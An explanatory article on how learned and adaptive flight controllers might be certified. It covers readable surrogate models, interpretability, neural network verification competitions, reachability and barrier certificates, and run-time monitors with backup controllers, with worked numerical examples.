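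The models were readable from the start but initially contained errors. The first model of the pole put the upright balance point in the wrong place, and a controller trained only on that model would have steered towards it. A task about reducing drag on a cylinder also used a fitted formula for the reward, the score that guides training. At first the formula tended to give high values when the true reward was low. Further data largely corrected both errors.

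A short formula does make some problems easy to spot. For a simulated swimming robot, SINDy-RL found that the reward was roughly the forward speed of the robot's front segment, although the real goal was the speed of the whole body. A reviewer can see from that single term that training rewards a stand-in for the goal, which would be much harder to find in a neural network.

But a formula can fit all the data and still be badly wrong. Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u, and engineers collect their data while a fixed controller applies u = −3x. The plant then always obeys x′ = −2x, so x′ = x + u, x′ = 4x + 2u and x′ = −2x all fit the data equally well. A method that prefers fewer terms will choose x′ = −2x over the true formula, and an engineer who read it would conclude that the plant is stable by itself and that the controls do nothing. This is the persistent excitation problem again, and solving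 it requires varied control inputs, not just a readable formula. Zolman and colleagues start by collecting data with such inputs, for example random ones.

Readable formulas also become unwieldy as the number of measurements grows. A polynomial with terms up to the third degree has 56 possible terms for five measured quantities and 62,196 for 70. One SINDy-RL task, controlling the flow past three cylinders, had 70 sensor readings, so the researchers first compressed them into a few mixtures of all the readings. The resulting formula is short, but to understand a term, an engineer must first work out what the mixtures in it represent. A formula written in airspeed and pitch angle would be far easier to link to a requirement.

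### Copying a network into a readable form

Networks are often easier to train than decision trees, so a developer can train a network first and then copy its behaviour into a tree that people can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a method for this called VIPER. It records the states that the network reaches and the action it takes in each, then fits a tree to that data. The tree makes mistakes and so reaches states that the network never did. VIPER adds those states to the data, with the action the network would take in each, and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

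Bastani and colleagues tried VIPER on a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle has to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The network got a perfect score over 50 games, and a decision tree with only 31 nodes also played perfectly. An automated solver then searched for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and it found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss.

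The researchers traced the failure to a region in which the tree took a clearly bad action. They added one node at the top of the tree to correct it, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each proof took less than five seconds. The original tree had earned perfect scores despite the flaw, and no one had spotted the flaw even though the tree was small enough to print on one page. Readability helped mainly with the repair, after the solver had found the failure.

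The network did not lose from that position, although Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it loses from others. If the network had been in service, with the tree as its official explanation, the solver would have found a fault that the network did not have. After the tree was repaired, the solver would have given a proof that might not hold for the network. Because the proof is about the tree, the tree should be the controller in service. Nobody then has to show that it matches the network, which was only a tool for producing it.

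A close copy can also inherit a bad objective. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart, then used VIPER to copy it into a decision tree. Both got the maximum score, but neither was stable in the control engineer's sense, because the score required only that the pole not fall too far. Copying a conventional optimal controller instead produced a provably stable tree, but the proof covers only states within 0.03 of the target, which for the pole's angle is less than two degrees.

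SINDy-RL includes a similar method, which fits a polynomial to imitate a trained network. An earlier version of the work, *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), gives results for the task of swinging up a pole. The polynomials' performance varies widely between tasks.

| Task | Readable copy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong | Tree, 31 nodes | Perfect score, like the network |
| Atari Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | Perfect score, like the network |
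| Running robot | Tree, 9,757 nodes | Score of 4,014, against 4,189 for the network |
| Swinging up a pole | Formula with at most 55 coefficients, from 4,674 network parameters | About as good as the network |
| Flow past three cylinders | Formula with 66 terms, from over 5,000 network parameters | Better than the network |
| Flow past one cylinder | Cubic formula | Drag cut by 3.7 per cent, against 8.7 for the network |

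The result with three cylinders is encouraging for the test of unseen inputs. The researchers trained the network at one flow condition, then tried both the network and the formula at three others, where the flow is chaotic. The formula kept the wake steadier.

With one cylinder, the network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and full rotation in the other. The polynomial copy was smooth and could not reproduce these jumps, so it gave weak commands where the network gave strong ones. Small errors then carried the copy into states for which it had little training data. Zolman and colleagues could see this because they had fitted many versions of the formula to resampled data and mapped how much the versions disagreed. The copy got stuck in regions where the disagreement was large. Such a map would help a certifier see where the formula has little support,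 but it would miss errors that all the versions share.

### Working out how a network computes

Some controllers may be too complex to copy without a serious loss of performance. Researchers can then try to reverse-engineer the original network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in planner or explicit model of the game. The researchers first used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, then followed how plans formed inside the network. Finally, they intervened on these plans and showed that this affected the network's behavior.

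This is stronger evidence than the probe on RAPTOR's memory, because the interventions show that the network uses the plans. Bush and colleagues also found that as the plans emerged in training, the network began to benefit from extra computing time before acting. A certifier would want to know this, since the same weights could behave differently on a slower computer. The planning method strongly resembled bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal at once. That comparison is qualitative, however, and evidence that a network plans does not rule out another mechanism that takes over on unusual boards. Sokoban also differs greatly from flight control, because it has exact rules and no sensor noise.

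Compact proofs are one way to measure how good an explanation of a network is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program V(θ, E) that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a bound close to the true accuracy, using a proof that needs little computation.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested the idea on small networks that pick the largest number from a list. Suppose the list has four numbers, each between 0 and 63. Running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists proves its accuracy exactly and requires no understanding of how it works. Now suppose the explanation is that the network gives most weight to the largest number and copies that number to its output. A program could check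 the weighting on the 2,016 pairs of different numbers and the copying on the 64 single numbers, then combine the results. If the explanation is wrong, these checks will support only a weak guarantee of accuracy, or none. The paper found preliminary evidence that proofs using more understanding need less computation, and that the strength of the guarantee could be used to grade how faithful the explanation is.

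Of these methods, this one comes closest to what a certifier needs, because a computer can check the proof without relying on anyone's judgement of the explanation. But it has worked only on toy networks with a single layer, and even there the researchers could not much shorten the part of the proof about what the network copies to its output. The main obstacle is the small errors that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose there are 100, each shifting the output by at most 0.01. If they shift it in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.1 or less. But a proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all shift it the same way and add up to 1. If the correct answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be right, but the proof cannot show it. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead of the worst one. That might let the method work on larger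 networks, but the certifier would get an estimate instead of a guarantee.

Compact proofs might also help with controllers that change. After an update, an engineer could run the same program with the new weights and the old explanation. If the limit stayed high, the explanation would still hold. This would work for occasional updates but probably not for learning in flight. The controller on the Citation updated its estimate of future tracking penalties 20 times a second, so it would make about 100 more updates during a proof that took five seconds, as the ones for Pong did.

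### Checking the internal model in operation

In 2020 Jha, Rushby and Shankar proposed model-centred assurance, which checks a system's internal model while the system runs. As *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) summarises it, a fast process builds a model of the world and predicts what the sensors will measure next. A large difference between prediction and measurement is called surprise, and it triggers a slower process that revises the model. To argue that the system is safe, developers must show that it handles surprise safely and that the fast process does not make systematic errors that cause no surprise.

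Jha and colleagues were considering systems that combine several sensors to perceive their surroundings, but the idea also suits a flight controller that estimates properties of the aircraft. The controller would keep testing its estimates against the aircraft's behavior, so engineers would not have to prove before the flight that the estimates will be right.

A model can be wrong and still predict correctly, which is a serious problem for adaptive control. Suppose the internal model is x′ = x + u. With a command of zero and a gain of 3, the controller sets u = −3x, so the model predicts x′ = −2x. Damage then changes the real aircraft to x′ = 4x + 2u. With the same gain, the aircraft still follows x′ = −2x, so every prediction is correct and the check finds nothing. If the controller later lowers its gain to 1.5 to save wear on the actuators, the model predicts that deviations will shrink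 at a rate of 0.5 per second. They actually grow at a rate of 1 per second, and the check can detect the error only after the aircraft has become unstable.

A changing command would have revealed the difference earlier, because the damaged aircraft responds twice as strongly to it. A prediction check therefore depends on varied conditions, and steady cruise provides little variety. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* recommends that ambiguity and novelty should also trigger the slower process. In this example, that would help only if the system had some other sign of the damage.

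Each of the methods is strong on some of the five tests and weak on others.

| Method | Faithful | Predicts unseen inputs | Excludes unintended functions | Others can check it | Stays true after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tree or formula that controls the plant itself | Yes, by construction | Yes | If small enough to review or prove | Yes | Only while frozen |
| Network in service, explained by a readable copy | Only where the two agree | Often, with no guarantee | No | Partly, by comparing samples | No |
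| Probes and interventions | Partly | For the concepts studied | No | Yes, by repeating the experiments | Researchers must repeat them |
| Compact proof | The limit measures it | On average, for the stated inputs | No, it limits how often errors occur | Yes, by computer | If someone reruns it |
| Prediction check in operation | Only if the controller acts on the model | One step at a time | No | Yes, from recorded data | Yes, if errors cause surprise |

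### Does certification need interpretability at all?

Engineers disagree about whether any of this is necessary. One argument for it is that unintended behaviour is open-ended, while a test or a proof checks only the properties that somebody thought to specify. On this view, showing that a controller does nothing else requires accounting for all its parts, as traceability does for ordinary software. EASA includes unintended behaviour among the purposes of explanation, which is consistent with this argument.

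The opposing argument is that a controller harms passengers through what it does, however it works inside. The makers of the neural fuel gauge obtained much of the usual evidence without tracing its weights to requirements, and Levy and Perl's statistical method does not use the weights. Some proofs cover every input in a region without explaining the network. People can also miss faults when they read a model, as the tree with 16 end points showed.

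The behavioural argument is convincing where testing can show that a controller meets the required failure rate. Testing cannot show this for catastrophic failures, so the case would have to rest on proofs, and engineers have to state each dangerous behaviour before they can prove that it never happens. An interpretation could in principle reveal a danger that nobody had listed. So far, though, interpretations have been complete only for controllers small enough for engineers to have written as ordinary software. Requiring a complete interpretation would therefore currently rule out large networks.

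The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin accepts that conclusion for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it. She also argues that readable models often perform just as well, so developers should try to build one before settling for an opaque one.

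Her first point is hard to dispute. The Pong tree, for example, lost where its network did not. Whether her second point holds depends on the task. Rudin's main examples are predictions from tables of data, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In the control tasks, readable copies matched or beat the network in several cases but achieved less than half of its drag reduction in another. In a safety-critical controller, lost performance can be dangerous. A readable controller that recovered fewer damaged aircraft than an opaque one would be safer only if its better evidence prevented more accidents than its weaker performance caused.

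EASA takes a position between these views. It treats confidence in a system's performance as a precondition for explaining it, so explanations add to behavioural evidence but do not replace it. Cima and colleagues were similarly cautious, and one aim of their project was to identify the gaps in learning assurance, "if any", that explainability could fill.

Rudin's advice is hardest to follow when a controller has to adapt to damage, which is the job adaptive control is most often meant to do. To build a readable model, engineers have to choose its terms in advance, and they choose them from what they know about an intact aircraft. If damage makes the aircraft behave in a way that none of the terms can represent, the controller will still fit the best formula it can, and that formula will be wrong even though every coefficient has a name and a plausible value.

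## Can a proof cover every behaviour that learning could produce?

The automated solver found a flaw in the Pong tree, despite the tree's perfect scores, because it checked all the starting positions together instead of sampling them. Similar tools exist for neural networks, and a proof from one could be strong evidence for a controller that nobody can read or test exhaustively. Learning makes such a proof harder, because it has to hold for gains or weights that do not exist yet.

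### What a network verifier does

A network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have, and searches the region for an input whose output violates the property. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the region, including the infinitely many that nobody tested. It may also run out of time before doing either.

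Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too high to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range of x at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs zero, so the sum is at most 1 and the property holds.

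Bound propagation works out limits layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the problem when those limits are too loose. The best tools now combine the two on graphics processors, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The neurons in this example are ReLUs, which are either on or off. Once a verifier has fixed which ones are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 undecided neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its method postpones splitting, which means checking a neuron's on and off cases separately. It lets neurons break the on-off rule temporarily while it searches, and repairs them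 one at a time. Often it needed to split on only about a tenth of the neurons.

### The collision avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The system used a look-up table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The system selects a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

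The researchers checked ten properties.

| Property | Result in 2017 | Total run time |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved on 1 network, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder straight ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved on 42 networks | 11 hours |
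| Advice is consistent in four specific situations | Proved, one network each | 89 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Violated on the one network tested | 11 hours |

The last violation was a real fault. The network disagreed with the table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations arose because the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable.

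Proofs covering larger regions of inputs took much longer. When Katz and colleagues checked whether small changes to one particular input could alter the advice, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

By 2025 these problems had become easy. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition that year with 186 problems, each giving tools 116 seconds to prove or refute a property of an ACAS Xu network. Three tools solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the competition that year and again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

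A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about an image network with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5 per cent of those about vision transformers with around 70,000. The designers had made the transformer set harder by removing problems that a simple method could solve.

Some of the work comes from aviation. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component, and six of the seven tools settled all 62 problems about them. The company also worked with EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, on *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which investigated how such proofs could contribute to assuring a learned system. Cofer (2023) describes an analysis of a Boeing collision avoidance network using the verifier Marabou. The analysis found that the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft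 flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

### From one decision to the closed loop

These proofs concern a single decision. Katz and colleagues could prove what a network would advise, but they left it to later work to show that following the advice would prevent a collision. To show that, engineers have to connect the network to a model of the system it controls and work out which states the two can reach together.

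In reachability analysis, a tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates every command the network could give for them. It then calculates every state the plant could reach before the next command, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for the period covered. Exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tool uses simpler sets that contain them, and the extra states can build up quickly.

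The plant from the worked example, x′ = x + u, shows how. Suppose a fixed controller applies u = −3x and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. The next x is then roughly 1.1x + 0.1u, which equals 0.8x, so an x that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.11 of zero after ten steps. A tool that ignores the link between x and u allows any u between −3 and 3 in the first step, so its bound on x is 1.4. Repeating this at every step raises the bound to 29 after ten steps. Good tools therefore keep track of how the command depends on the state.

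Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four such tools to 12 control problems, including these:

| Problem | Period covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from a braking car | 5 s | All four tools proved it safe, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes; a third could not |
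| Simplified aeroplane staying within limits on position and attitude | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft obeying a speed limit as it approaches another | 40 s | No tool settled it |

The spacecraft looked safe in simulation, but the calculated sets grew too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the spacecraft's position. None of the 12 problems had a controller with more than about a thousand neurons or covered more than 40 seconds.

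One problem combined collision avoidance advice with the pilot's response. The aircraft was descending towards another about 130 feet below and had to stay more than 100 feet from it vertically for ten seconds. At a descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, the tools could prove that it would if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same networks, choosing the worst permitted acceleration led to a violation.

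Developers can also train a controller to be easier to prove safe. For a robot steering around an obstacle, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states at a time.

### Certificates that hold for all time

A proof about the next 40 seconds is of limited use on a flight of several hours. A certificate function has no such time limit, because it shows that if a condition holds now, it will still hold after the next step, and therefore after every later one. In the inequalities below, x⁺ is the state that follows x when the controller is running.

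A Lyapunov certificate shows that the system settles at its target, here x = 0. It is a continuous function V with

V(0) = 0, and for every other x in the region, V(x) > 0 and V(x⁺) < V(x)

The region has to be one that the system cannot leave, so engineers usually take all the states where V is below some limit. A barrier certificate shows that the system never becomes unsafe. It is a function B with

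- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(x⁺) ≤ 0 whenever B(x) ≤ 0

In the example above, x⁺ = 0.8x. The function V = x² shrinks by 36 per cent at every step, which proves that x settles at zero. The function B = x² − 1 proves that if x starts within 1 of zero, it always stays within 1 of zero. The crude interval calculation could not prove this for even one step.

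Nobody knows such a function in advance for a complicated plant, so researchers often train another network to serve as the certificate. A verifier then checks the inequalities over the whole region. This is harder than checking one decision because it involves the controller, the plant and the certificate together. One set of problems in the 2025 competition combined all three into single networks for common control tasks with two to six state variables. The certificates came in two versions, one after initial training and one after further tuning. The winning tool proved six of the 12 certificates correct and found counterexamples to the other six, so a trained certificate can't be relied on until it has been verified.

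Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to deep reinforcement learning in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. Their controller had to guide a simulated spacecraft to a goal without entering unsafe states. A single certificate for the whole task was difficult to train and verify, so they designed a sequence of certificates that together covered it. They then used network verifiers to prove that the controller would reach its goal and stay safe on the way. The guarantee applies to one frozen controller and to a spacecraft whose equations the researchers knew.

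Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2025) dropped the second of these conditions in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*. Without equations for the plant, they could not verify a certificate beforehand, so they monitored the running system, collected the behaviour that violated the safety property, and used it to retrain both the controller and its certificate. This raised the proportion of safe runs on two control tasks. It is a sensible way to improve a controller, but it again leaves the controller without a proof, and it uses only violations that have already happened. For an airliner, those violations would have to come from simulation or from breaching a limit set well short of danger.

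### Proving every gain in a range

If the gain changes in service, a proof about the old gain may not apply to the new one. One answer is to confine learning to a fixed range and prove that every gain in the range is safe.

With feedback that arrives d seconds late, the plant in the worked example obeys

x′ = ax − kx(t − d)

For a fixed gain k greater than a, the loop is stable for delays below arccos(a/k)/√(k² − a²), the limit derived earlier. Suppose projection keeps k between 2 and 5, and the engineer knows only that a lies between 0 and 1.5. The limits at the corners of this range are:

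| | a = 0 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **k = 2** | 0.785 s | 0.546 s |
| **k = 5** | 0.314 s | 0.265 s |

The limit is no lower between the corners than at the worst corner, because it falls as either a or k rises. With a = k cos θ, the limit is θ/(k sin θ). Raising a while k stays fixed makes θ smaller, which lowers θ/sin θ. For a fixed positive a, the limit also equals θ/(a tan θ), and raising k makes θ larger, which lowers θ/tan θ. When a is zero, the limit is π/(2k), which also falls as k rises. The worst case is therefore k = 5 with a = 1.5, and every frozen gain in the range is stable for any delay below 0.265 seconds.

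One calculation has covered infinitely many gains and plants. It gives the kind of region Wilkinson and colleagues wanted, where one result holds for every learned state. The region was easy to find because the limit changes in only one direction as each quantity rises. Nobody can expect the same of a network's weights. A verifier can allow each weight to vary within a small interval, but the effects add up. If a neuron has 50 inputs of size 1 and each weight may move by 0.01, its sum may move by up to 0.5, and the next layer can magnify the change. The intervals may have to be so narrow that the network can hardly learn.

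### Why a changing gain needs a stronger proof

The 0.265-second result covers every frozen gain but not a gain that changes quickly. A system can be stable at every fixed setting and still become unstable when the setting changes at the wrong moments.

A system that is stable at every fixed gain can become unstable when the gain changes over time. For example, the lightly damped oscillator x″ = −kx − 0.1x′ settles down for any fixed gain k between 2 and 5. But suppose k is 2 whenever x moves away from the centre and 5 whenever it moves back. The weak pull lets x travel further out, and the strong pull brings it back faster. Without damping, its speed at the centre would grow by a factor of √(5/2), or about 1.58, in each half-swing. Damping reduces the factor to about 1.44, so the oscillation still grows rapidly. A learning rule can produce this timing by accident, because it calculates the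 gain from the same x that is oscillating.

Engineers can deal with this by limiting how fast the gain may change. If the system is stable with some margin at every fixed gain, and the gain changes slowly enough, the system remains stable as the gain changes. Fast learning can easily change the gain too quickly. With an adaptation gain of 10 and a deviation of 1, the rule in the worked example would raise k from 2 to 5 in 0.3 seconds, about as long as the delay.

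Another possibility is a proof that allows k to change in any way within its range. During the delay, x can move by at most (a + 5)d times its recent peak, so the outdated measurement can alter the feedback by at most k(a + 5)d times that peak. The loop is stable if this is smaller than the net pull towards zero, k − a, which gives

d < (1 − a/k)/(a + 5)

The worst case is now k = 2 with a = 1.5, and the limit is 0.038 seconds, a seventh of the earlier figure. The true limit for a gain that may change arbitrarily lies between these two figures. An aircraft with a delay of 0.1 seconds would pass the frozen test comfortably, but this argument would not prove it safe while learning.

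### Proving the learning rule itself

The 0.038-second limit is cautious partly because it allows for changes that the learning rule would never make. A proof can instead include the rule by treating the gain as part of the state. The basic adaptive stability proof and Tiwari's verification of an adaptive flight controller both do this.

With no delay and a command of zero, the quantity (k − a)² + gx² in the worked example stays constant, as before, whatever the value of a. Suppose g is 1, k starts between 2 and 3, and x starts within 1 of zero. The highest gain the rule can ever reach is

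1.5 + √((3 − 1.5)² + 1) = 3.30

This is a barrier argument in x and k together. It holds however fast k changes, and it needs no imposed limit because the rule itself cannot raise k any further. But it depends on the assumptions about the plant. A constant disturbance w adds 2gxw to the quantity's rate of change. When x and w have the same sign, the quantity grows and the barrier fails, so the proof does not rule out parameter drift under such a disturbance. To cover a real aircraft, engineers would have to add the disturbance, the delay and any dead zone or projection to the model, then look for a new certificate.

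The same approach applies to a network with fixed weights and a memory, such as RAPTOR. The proof doesn't have to cover a range of weights, but RAPTOR's 16 memory values become part of the state. The quadrotor in the 2026 competition had 12 state variables, so adding RAPTOR's memory would make 28. The proof would also have to cover every quadrotor the controller might fly. If thousands of weights change in flight, each one adds another state variable, and the problem is far larger than any that Sasaki and colleagues describe.

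### Repeating the proof before each update

A developer can check a network after it has learned, which avoids having to predict what it will learn. One copy of the network flies the aircraft with frozen weights while another copy learns. From time to time, the developer freezes the learning copy and runs the verifier on it. The new weights go into service only if every proof succeeds.

This has a clear advantage over testing, because retraining can make earlier test hours irrelevant, while a developer can repeat a proof in full for the new weights. Infrequent updates also give the aircraft time to settle between changes, which avoids the problem of the swing. The language that the competitions use for properties has also become better suited to the job. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version that can refer to several networks at once, so an engineer could require that the new network's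 command never differs from the old one's by more than half a degree.

At 116 seconds each, the 186 ACAS Xu problems could take six hours on one machine. That is acceptable for an overnight update, and several machines could share the work. But like compact proofs, the method is too slow to check every update of a controller that learns many times a second. It is also too slow for an aircraft that has just lost part of its tail and needs new weights within seconds. Even with a faster verifier, the proof would need a model of the damaged aircraft.

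Repeated checking also makes verifier errors matter more, and such errors occurred in the 2025 competition. The team behind α,β-CROWN designed 50 of the problems to have hidden counterexamples, and its own tool found all 50. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported proofs for 12 of these problems, and CORA did so for 18. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each learn separately and update daily, one update in 100 is dangerous, and the verifier wrongly accepts one dangerous update in 1,000. Three or four dangerous updates would then enter service every year. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output their proofs so that a separate program could check them.

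### What a proof leaves open

A proof about a closed loop applies only to the plant as modelled. In one set of competition problems, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions about the stability of a network flying a quadrotor, but the quadrotor was modelled by a small network trained to approximate the real equations. Assumptions about timing can also change the result. Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools proved a pendulum controller correct when it updated its command at fixed intervals. The fourth tool modelled the command as changing continuously, and found that the same controller failed. Damage can also take the aircraft outside the range assumed in a proof, and the proof provides no way to detect this.

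Sensors raise a similar problem. ACAS Xu takes a distance and an angle as inputs, and a proof about its advice assumes both are correct. Another controller steers a taxiing aircraft by camera, and nobody can write down the set of all possible pictures of a taxiway. Researchers therefore replaced the camera with a network that generates pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Six tools settled all 60 problems about this system. Their proofs cover only the pictures the generator can produce, which may not include glare, snow or a dirty lens.

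Someone also has to choose which properties to check. Ten properties of ACAS Xu are far from a complete specification, and one of them turned out to require something unnecessary. A proof links a requirement to the whole network but not to individual weights. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) recommends additional standards and means of compliance for this gap.

Finally, a proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the code that runs on the aircraft. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. In 2025 the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. For 2026 they specified which software version to use for checking and tightened the rules, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases will still depend on the implementation.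 Developers can reduce the problem by proving a stricter property. If a command must stay below 10 degrees and rounding can change it by at most 0.001 degrees, a proof that it stays below 9.99 degrees is enough. Developers can then use ordinary DO-178C methods to show that the code carries out the network's arithmetic.

The FAA's June 2026 review of verification methods for learned systems, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, finds that developers and regulators are still unsure how to certify such systems with confidence and need better ways to handle the uncertainty in learned models. It recommends new standards and certification processes written specifically for AI, with more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, before the competition results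 described here. Faster solvers have since made a frozen network somewhat easier to check, but they do not supply a model of a damaged aircraft or a complete list of properties to prove.

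## Can a monitor and a simple backup controller make up for an uncertified one?

In most of the flight trials described earlier, a pilot could take over from the adaptive controller or switch it off. Run-time assurance automates that safeguard. Engineers leave the learned controller unproved and focus certification on a monitor that can overrule it and a simple controller that can replace it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

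### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Rushby credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha. The untrusted controller normally flies the aircraft. Engineers build the rest of the system around it in five steps:

1. They list the states that the aircraft must never enter, such as any height below a safety floor.
2. They design a backup controller simple enough to certify by conventional methods.
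3. They work out the recoverable region, which contains every state from which the backup can keep the aircraft out of the forbidden states for good.
4. They build a monitor that checks, many times a second, whether the aircraft will still be in the recoverable region by the time the backup can act.
5. They add a switch that gives control to the backup if the check fails, and returns it once the aircraft is well inside the region again.

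The recoverable region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time.

*Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues) cites the Boeing 777 as an example of this kind of protection. Its main controller is complex and highly optimised. A secondary controller, based on the older 747's control laws, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that earlier design.

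The design is attractive for learning controllers because the safety argument does not depend on their weights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A controller could update its gains 50 times a second without affecting the argument, as long as the monitor, the backup and the aircraft do not change.

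### An altitude floor

Suppose an aircraft has to stay above a minimum height and is descending towards it at 50 m/s. The backup takes 0.5 seconds to take effect, and can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at 10 m/s². The aircraft drops 25 metres during the delay and another 50²/(2 × 10) = 125 metres before it stops descending, so recovery needs 150 metres. At half the descent rate, recovery would need about 44 metres, so the monitor has to check height and descent rate together.

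These figures assume that the untrusted controller holds the descent steady during the half-second delay, but a faulty controller might push the nose down. If it accelerates the aircraft downwards at 10 m/s² during the delay, the aircraft reaches 55 m/s and needs about 178 metres to recover. A careful designer would use the larger figure, since the monitor is supposed to work however badly the untrusted controller behaves.

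If damage halves the available pull-up to 5 m/s², recovery needs 25 + 250 = 275 metres, even with a steady descent during the delay. A monitor set for the healthy aircraft triggers recovery at 150 metres above the floor, which is 125 metres too late. The aircraft passes through the floor at about 35 m/s and levels off 125 metres below it. This happens even though the monitor, switch and backup all work as specified, because the specification was based on the healthy aircraft's pull-up.

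The designer could set the monitor to 275 metres from the outset. But it would then overrule the untrusted controller on a healthy aircraft with 2.5 seconds to spare, and it would still act too late if the damage were any worse.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A Simplex switch discards everything the untrusted controller asks for. A safety filter makes only the smallest change that keeps the command safe. To do this, it needs a measure h of how far the aircraft is inside the recoverable region, with h positive inside and zero at the edge. It allows a command only if

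h′ + ch ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and c is a positive number that the designer chooses. Deep inside the region, ch is large and the aircraft may approach the edge quickly. At the edge, ch is zero and h may not fall any further. Even if the untrusted controller always pushes as far as the filter allows, h shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᶜᵗ and never reaches zero. A barrier certificate uses similar mathematics to prove a controller safe before flight, whereas the filter applies the condition to each command as it arrives.

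In the altitude example, let z be the height above the floor, v the descent rate and u the upward acceleration. Leaving out the delay, the aircraft needs v²/20 metres to recover, so h = z − v²/20. Its rate of change is h′ = −v + vu/10, and the condition becomes

u ≥ 10(1 − ch/v)

With c at 1 per second and a descent rate of 50 m/s, the filter sets these limits:

| Height above the floor | h | Least upward acceleration allowed |
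|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 75 m | −5 m/s², so the descent may still steepen |
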